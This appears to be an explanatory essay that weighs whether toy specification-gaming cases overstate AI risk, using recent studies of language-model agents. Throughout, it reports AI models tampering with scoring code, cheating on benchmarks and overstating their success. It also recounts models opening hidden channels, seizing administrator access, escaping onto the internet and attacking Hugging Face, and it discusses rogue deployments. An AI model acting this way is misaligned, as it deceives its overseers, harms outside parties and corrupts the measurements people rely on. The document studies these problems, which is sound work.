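A system can learn an unintended goal even when the reward in training was correct. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it is why a correct reward would not be enough, although that is the most tempting conclusion to draw from the examples. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin, which was always at the far right in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) then moved the coin to random places, and the agent generally ignored it and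 ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not favour one over the other. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agent find it anywhere.

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an "expert" that did so. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following it and lost reward, even though it could observe the losses. The circling boat, by contrast, scored very well by its own reward function, so learners can quickly tell the two problems apart by checking the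 score.

The boundary between specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation is less clear if "specification" includes the training environment, as it does for Krakovna and colleagues. A coin that never moves is then a specification error too, like the order of the food in the mushroom experiment. But better training environments may not eliminate the problem. Shah and colleagues imagine two advanced systems, one that does what its designers intend and one that has a different goal but knows its designers would penalise it for pursuing that goal. Both would behave the same way in training, so even a perfect reward could produce either. They present this as a possibility and call for research into how likely goal misgeneralisation is in practice.

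## Do toy cases overstate the risk?

A viewer can accept all nine cases in the video and still think they are a poor guide to the AI systems people use now. Critics give several reasons, some much stronger than others.

### Real floors don't have simulator bugs

A robot that slides along because of faulty simulated physics couldn't do so on a real floor. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that such cases can look amusing but irrelevant to real deployments. They reply that the underlying fault is the designer's false assumption that the simulator's physics is correct, and that people who design real systems make assumptions too.

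That reply is right, although exploits of simulated physics don't carry over to the real world. Sims's twitching swimmers would go nowhere in a real pool, and nobody should expect a real robot to find free energy. The problem of buggy software does carry over, because a language model that works on a computer is surrounded by programs that people wrote, often including the one that grades it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes OpenAI's model o3 interfering with scoring code so that an empty solution looked both correct and almost instantaneous.

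Gaming doesn't need a bug either, since the boat race had none. It also happens outside toy settings. The Roomba was a real robot in a real home, and ChatGPT has a huge number of users. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recounts how several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins. The reward model OpenAI had trained to encourage a "nerdy" persona happened to give higher scores to text that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then used some of that text to train further models, which picked up the habit.

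### A list of failures has no denominator

This objection is correct, and adding more examples to the list would not answer it. Answering it requires also counting the runs where nothing went wrong, which researchers have now done for language models.

METR found that o3 gamed its task in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was roughly 30 percent, more than 43 times as high, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually did it in every run. METR gives a few possible reasons for the difference: on RE-Bench the model could read the entire scoring function, the tasks may have been harder, and the software connecting the model to its tools was different. Because the two rates are so far apart, quoting either one alone would be misleading.

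Results from later benchmarks vary just as widely. Thaman measured exploit rates from zero, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9 percent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer agents, with overall scores from 11.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7. Each score is an average over ten categories of task, from mathematical research to board games. In most categories, the researchers planted a clue that led to something the agent wasn't supposed to use, such as another candidate's answer, and counted how often the agent went after it.

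Those alarming figures don't show how often agents cheat at ordinary work. The researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents to cheat, and some could not be passed honestly. In one, the agent had to count about a thousand jigsaw pieces by eye, but the checking program rejected the true count and accepted only a planted number. In another, the checker for protein designs accepted only planted sequences. The agents had no way of knowing this at the start. It is worth studying what agents do when their honest attempts keep failing, but most jobs aren't like that. Results also varied widely by category. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 71.9 percent overall but never cheated in software engineering.

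The number of runs that count as gaming is uncertain too. METR had to decide whether to count runs in which o3 tried to read an answer file that didn't exist, and it did. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a coding benchmark. The reviewing model judged that 63 percent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Looking up a fix spoils a test result, but as Phan and colleagues point out, an ordinary customer who wants a bug fixed may be quite happy for the agent to do it.

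The best evidence about everyday use in Rogero's review comes from Transluce, a research group that examined transcripts of real coding sessions. It found high rates of agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work, and classed nearly 2 percent as severe. That figure is much lower than the benchmark scores but still much too high to dismiss the behaviour as something that happens only in the lab. The 2 percent isn't a rate of specification gaming alone, because overstating success is a broader category.

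### The failures were harmless, and people caught them

Toy cases such as the simulated boat hurt no one. Researchers saw what had gone wrong, usually laughed, and changed the reward. In 2025 METR took a similar view of o3, calling its cheating "relatively benign (if annoying)". The model openly described what it was doing, and its code usually failed in obvious ways.

A year later, METR still partly held this view. METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. But Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, in the same evaluation, METR called it a reassuring sign that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour.

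Krakovna's list is weak support for this objection because it includes only exploits that somebody noticed. Readers can't tell from it whether people caught nearly all exploits or only a few.

Events in 2026 weakened the objection further. In Rogero's account, OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software management system for over two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July. The company revoked the access, patched the holes and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests. This specification gaming had victims outside OpenAI, which had neither noticed the problem quickly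 nor fixed it.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

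AISI also tested whether models would remain as open as o3 was. When asked about their attempts to cheat, models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI acknowledges that some of this may be honest misunderstanding of the rules, but an overseer who relies on confessions will miss cases either way.

METR warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it gaming its specification, they also reward any gaming the monitor misses. It cites OpenAI research in which models trained this way went on cheating in ways that were harder to detect. METR suggests using the monitor to find the exploit and then fixing the scoring function, without penalising the model. This is slower and has the difficulties of closing loopholes one at a time.

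Even gaming that harms nobody directly can ruin a measurement. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives the estimate as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The second figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. Anyone relying on the estimate, perhaps to decide whether the model was safe to release, could be wrong about its capability by a factor of more than twenty.

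### When gaming spreads

Gaming may also affect the rest of a model's behaviour. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to game its tests, then trained it on real Anthropic coding environments that were vulnerable to those exploits. According to Rogero's summary, learning to game drastically increased other bad behaviour that the model was never trained to show, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

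If that result holds generally, it is the best reason to reject the "harmless" objection, because a trivial exploit in training could lead to behaviour that isn't trivial. But the researchers supplied the knowledge of the exploits and chose environments where the exploits would work, so the experiment shows only what can follow once a model learns to game, not how often ordinary training gets that far.

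They also found a simple remedy, which they call inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that gaming is acceptable. The model still games, but it shows much less of the wider misbehaviour. One natural reading is that the misbehaviour came more from practising something the model thought was forbidden than from the exploit itself. Rogero notes that the reason the remedy works is poorly understood and that other researchers have found gaps in it. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it as one defence among several.

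### Language models know what people mean

One argument that toy cases overstate the risk is that they belong to a past era of literal-minded optimisers. The CoastRunners agent had no concept of a race, but a modern language model can explain what a race is for, what the organisers want and why circling in a lagoon would disappoint them. METR accepts this contrast, writing that a lack of understanding could explain the historical examples and that the CoastRunners agent couldn't even have known it was gaming.

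*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) put language models into a text version of an old toy boat race, a small circuit of arrow tiles, without telling them the goal. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off one tile repeatedly, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out that it should go around and completed laps. The paper presents the first result as reward hacking, but the looping model also collected less of the visible reward, about 9 points against 24. The CoastRunners boat looped because looping earned more reward. GPT-5-mini was just playing badly, so its result is weak evidence of gaming. Qwen's laps are fairly good evidence that some models can infer a goal nobody has stated.

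The best-known evidence on the other side is Palisade Research's chess study, in which reasoning models hacked the game unprompted. The models played through a command line, and in the first results o1-preview tried to hack the game in 45 of 122 attempts. Critics replied that the instructions invited this, because they told the models to win against an opponent that no language model could beat by playing normally, and didn't forbid tampering. One critic compared the study to waving at some scattered branches and asking landscapers to clear up the mess. If they also removed an unlabelled sculpture made of branches, that would show that the instructions were bad but reveal very little about the landscapers.

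Phan and colleagues have since shown how much the wording of a prompt can matter, using a different chess test from 2026 in which the model could access a chess engine. The original prompt described the test as measuring the ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". They changed only that sentence, to refer to chess ability "with other players". GPT-6 Astra's use of the engine fell from 18 of 20 games to 3, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 6 to none.

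The critics were largely right about tests of this kind. A high rate of specification gaming under an impossible instruction mostly reflects the instruction, so a teacher who shows the Palisade study should also show the prompt. But the criticism doesn't explain the three remaining games or the results of tests where the intention was clear.

In such cases, Anthropic asks whether the model made an ordinary mistake or understood the conflict and went ahead anyway. The two explanations call for different safeguards. To decide between them, its researchers look at what the model seemed to believe, what else it could have done, what it wrote in its reasoning and how it behaved in similar runs. They treat the written reasoning with caution because it may not reflect what drove the behaviour.

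Some of METR's o3 cases look like the second kind. After o3 produced one plan to game its task, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes", so those may have been real misreadings. METR also tested different prompts on one RE-Bench task, with 20 runs each. Under the original prompt, o3 planned to game the task in 16 runs. Asking it not to cheat also gave 16, and asking it to use only methods the designer likely intended gave 19, an increase that could easily be chance. Presenting the work as helping Alzheimer's research gave 14, though METR admits that the model could probably tell the scenario was contrived.

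Phan and colleagues describe a starker episode. Claude Opus 5 was designing proteins for what looked like a promotion test, and after seven rejected designs it found a colleague's files. It wrote that using them would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, then opened them in its next action. Evidently, a model can understand what is intended and still not do it. The boat couldn't have failed this way, because it had only its score to guide it.

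### Whether instructions and training help

Understanding does give developers something to work with. Nobody could ask the boat to race properly, but people can ask a language model. Phan and colleagues added one of two short reminders to their prompts and recorded the average cheating score, in percent, across the ten categories:

| Agent | No reminder | "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work." | "Don't cheat!" |
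|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 47.4 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 46.0 | 16.3 | 13.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 36.7 | 22.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 74.9 | 79.6 | 58.9 |

A one-sentence warning removed most of the problem for GPT-6 Astra but did little for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such warnings had made little difference to o3 a year earlier, though the tasks were different. People don't normally attach a warning like this to every request, and Phan and colleagues argue that tests with explicit prohibitions may therefore underestimate the problem in ordinary use.

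Giving the model an honest alternative can also reduce specification gaming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a data-entry job in which one of the task files was empty, but a crude check required an answer for every file. Models often made up an answer for the empty file. When the researchers told them to skip any task they couldn't do, the rate of made-up answers fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 percent. The instruction helped less on coding problems that contained a faulty test.

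Training can make specification gaming more or less common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning. Across eight settings, the later model in every pair gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. A model that started at 10 percent would have ended between 13 and 27 percent. The increase was far larger on coding tasks, perhaps because much of the training consisted of coding. This evidence suggests that reinforcement learning, the method that produced the looping boat, also makes language models game more, even though they start with much more information about what people want.

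However, with the sycophancy category excluded, Claude Opus 5 averaged 48.8 percent on *CheatBench* and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged about 11 percent. Phan and colleagues don't establish the cause, but such a large drop between successive versions suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce the problem. AISI found no clear trend with capability in its own tests and attributes the differences between models largely to how companies train them.

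However, a low score can depend on the agent software the model runs in. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6 percent in Meta's own software and 96.6 percent in a general-purpose alternative.

### A looping boat is a long way from catastrophe

For a failure like the boat's to lead to disaster, an AI system would have to have goals beyond its task, or at least act as if it did. It would also have to gain resources or access that people hadn't given it, keep them when people tried to take them back, and do all this at a scale that people couldn't contain. None of the nine cases in the video is evidence for or against any of these conditions being met.

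Newer evidence supplies part of what is missing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), published before the attack on Hugging Face became known, summarises an investigation of the strongest models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or appear to have finished them. On the hardest tasks, 16 percent of apparently successful runs involved cheating, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a post in an advocacy newsletter. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment, so its worry doesn't rest on toy cases.

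The Hugging Face attack added to the evidence because it involved administrator control and a hidden channel of communication, the sort of means that instrumental convergence predicts. The goal was apparently a better test score, and nothing in Rogero's account suggests that the models pursued control for its own sake. That is somewhat reassuring about their aims but less so about the consequences, since Hugging Face was under attack either way.

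It also matters whether gaming is a set of habits, triggered by situations that resemble training, or a more general pursuit of whatever the grader rewards. Habits should be easier to predict and to train away one by one. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests, so its behaviour there must have carried over from training, which fits either account. Rogero describes more direct evidence from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research. The researchers gave versions of o3 different beliefs about what users wanted and what the grader would reward, then watched what the model did when the two conflicted. It strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and increasingly so as training went on. This supports the second, more worrying account, though the evidence comes from only one model.

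METR judged in early 2026 that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. It thought they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.
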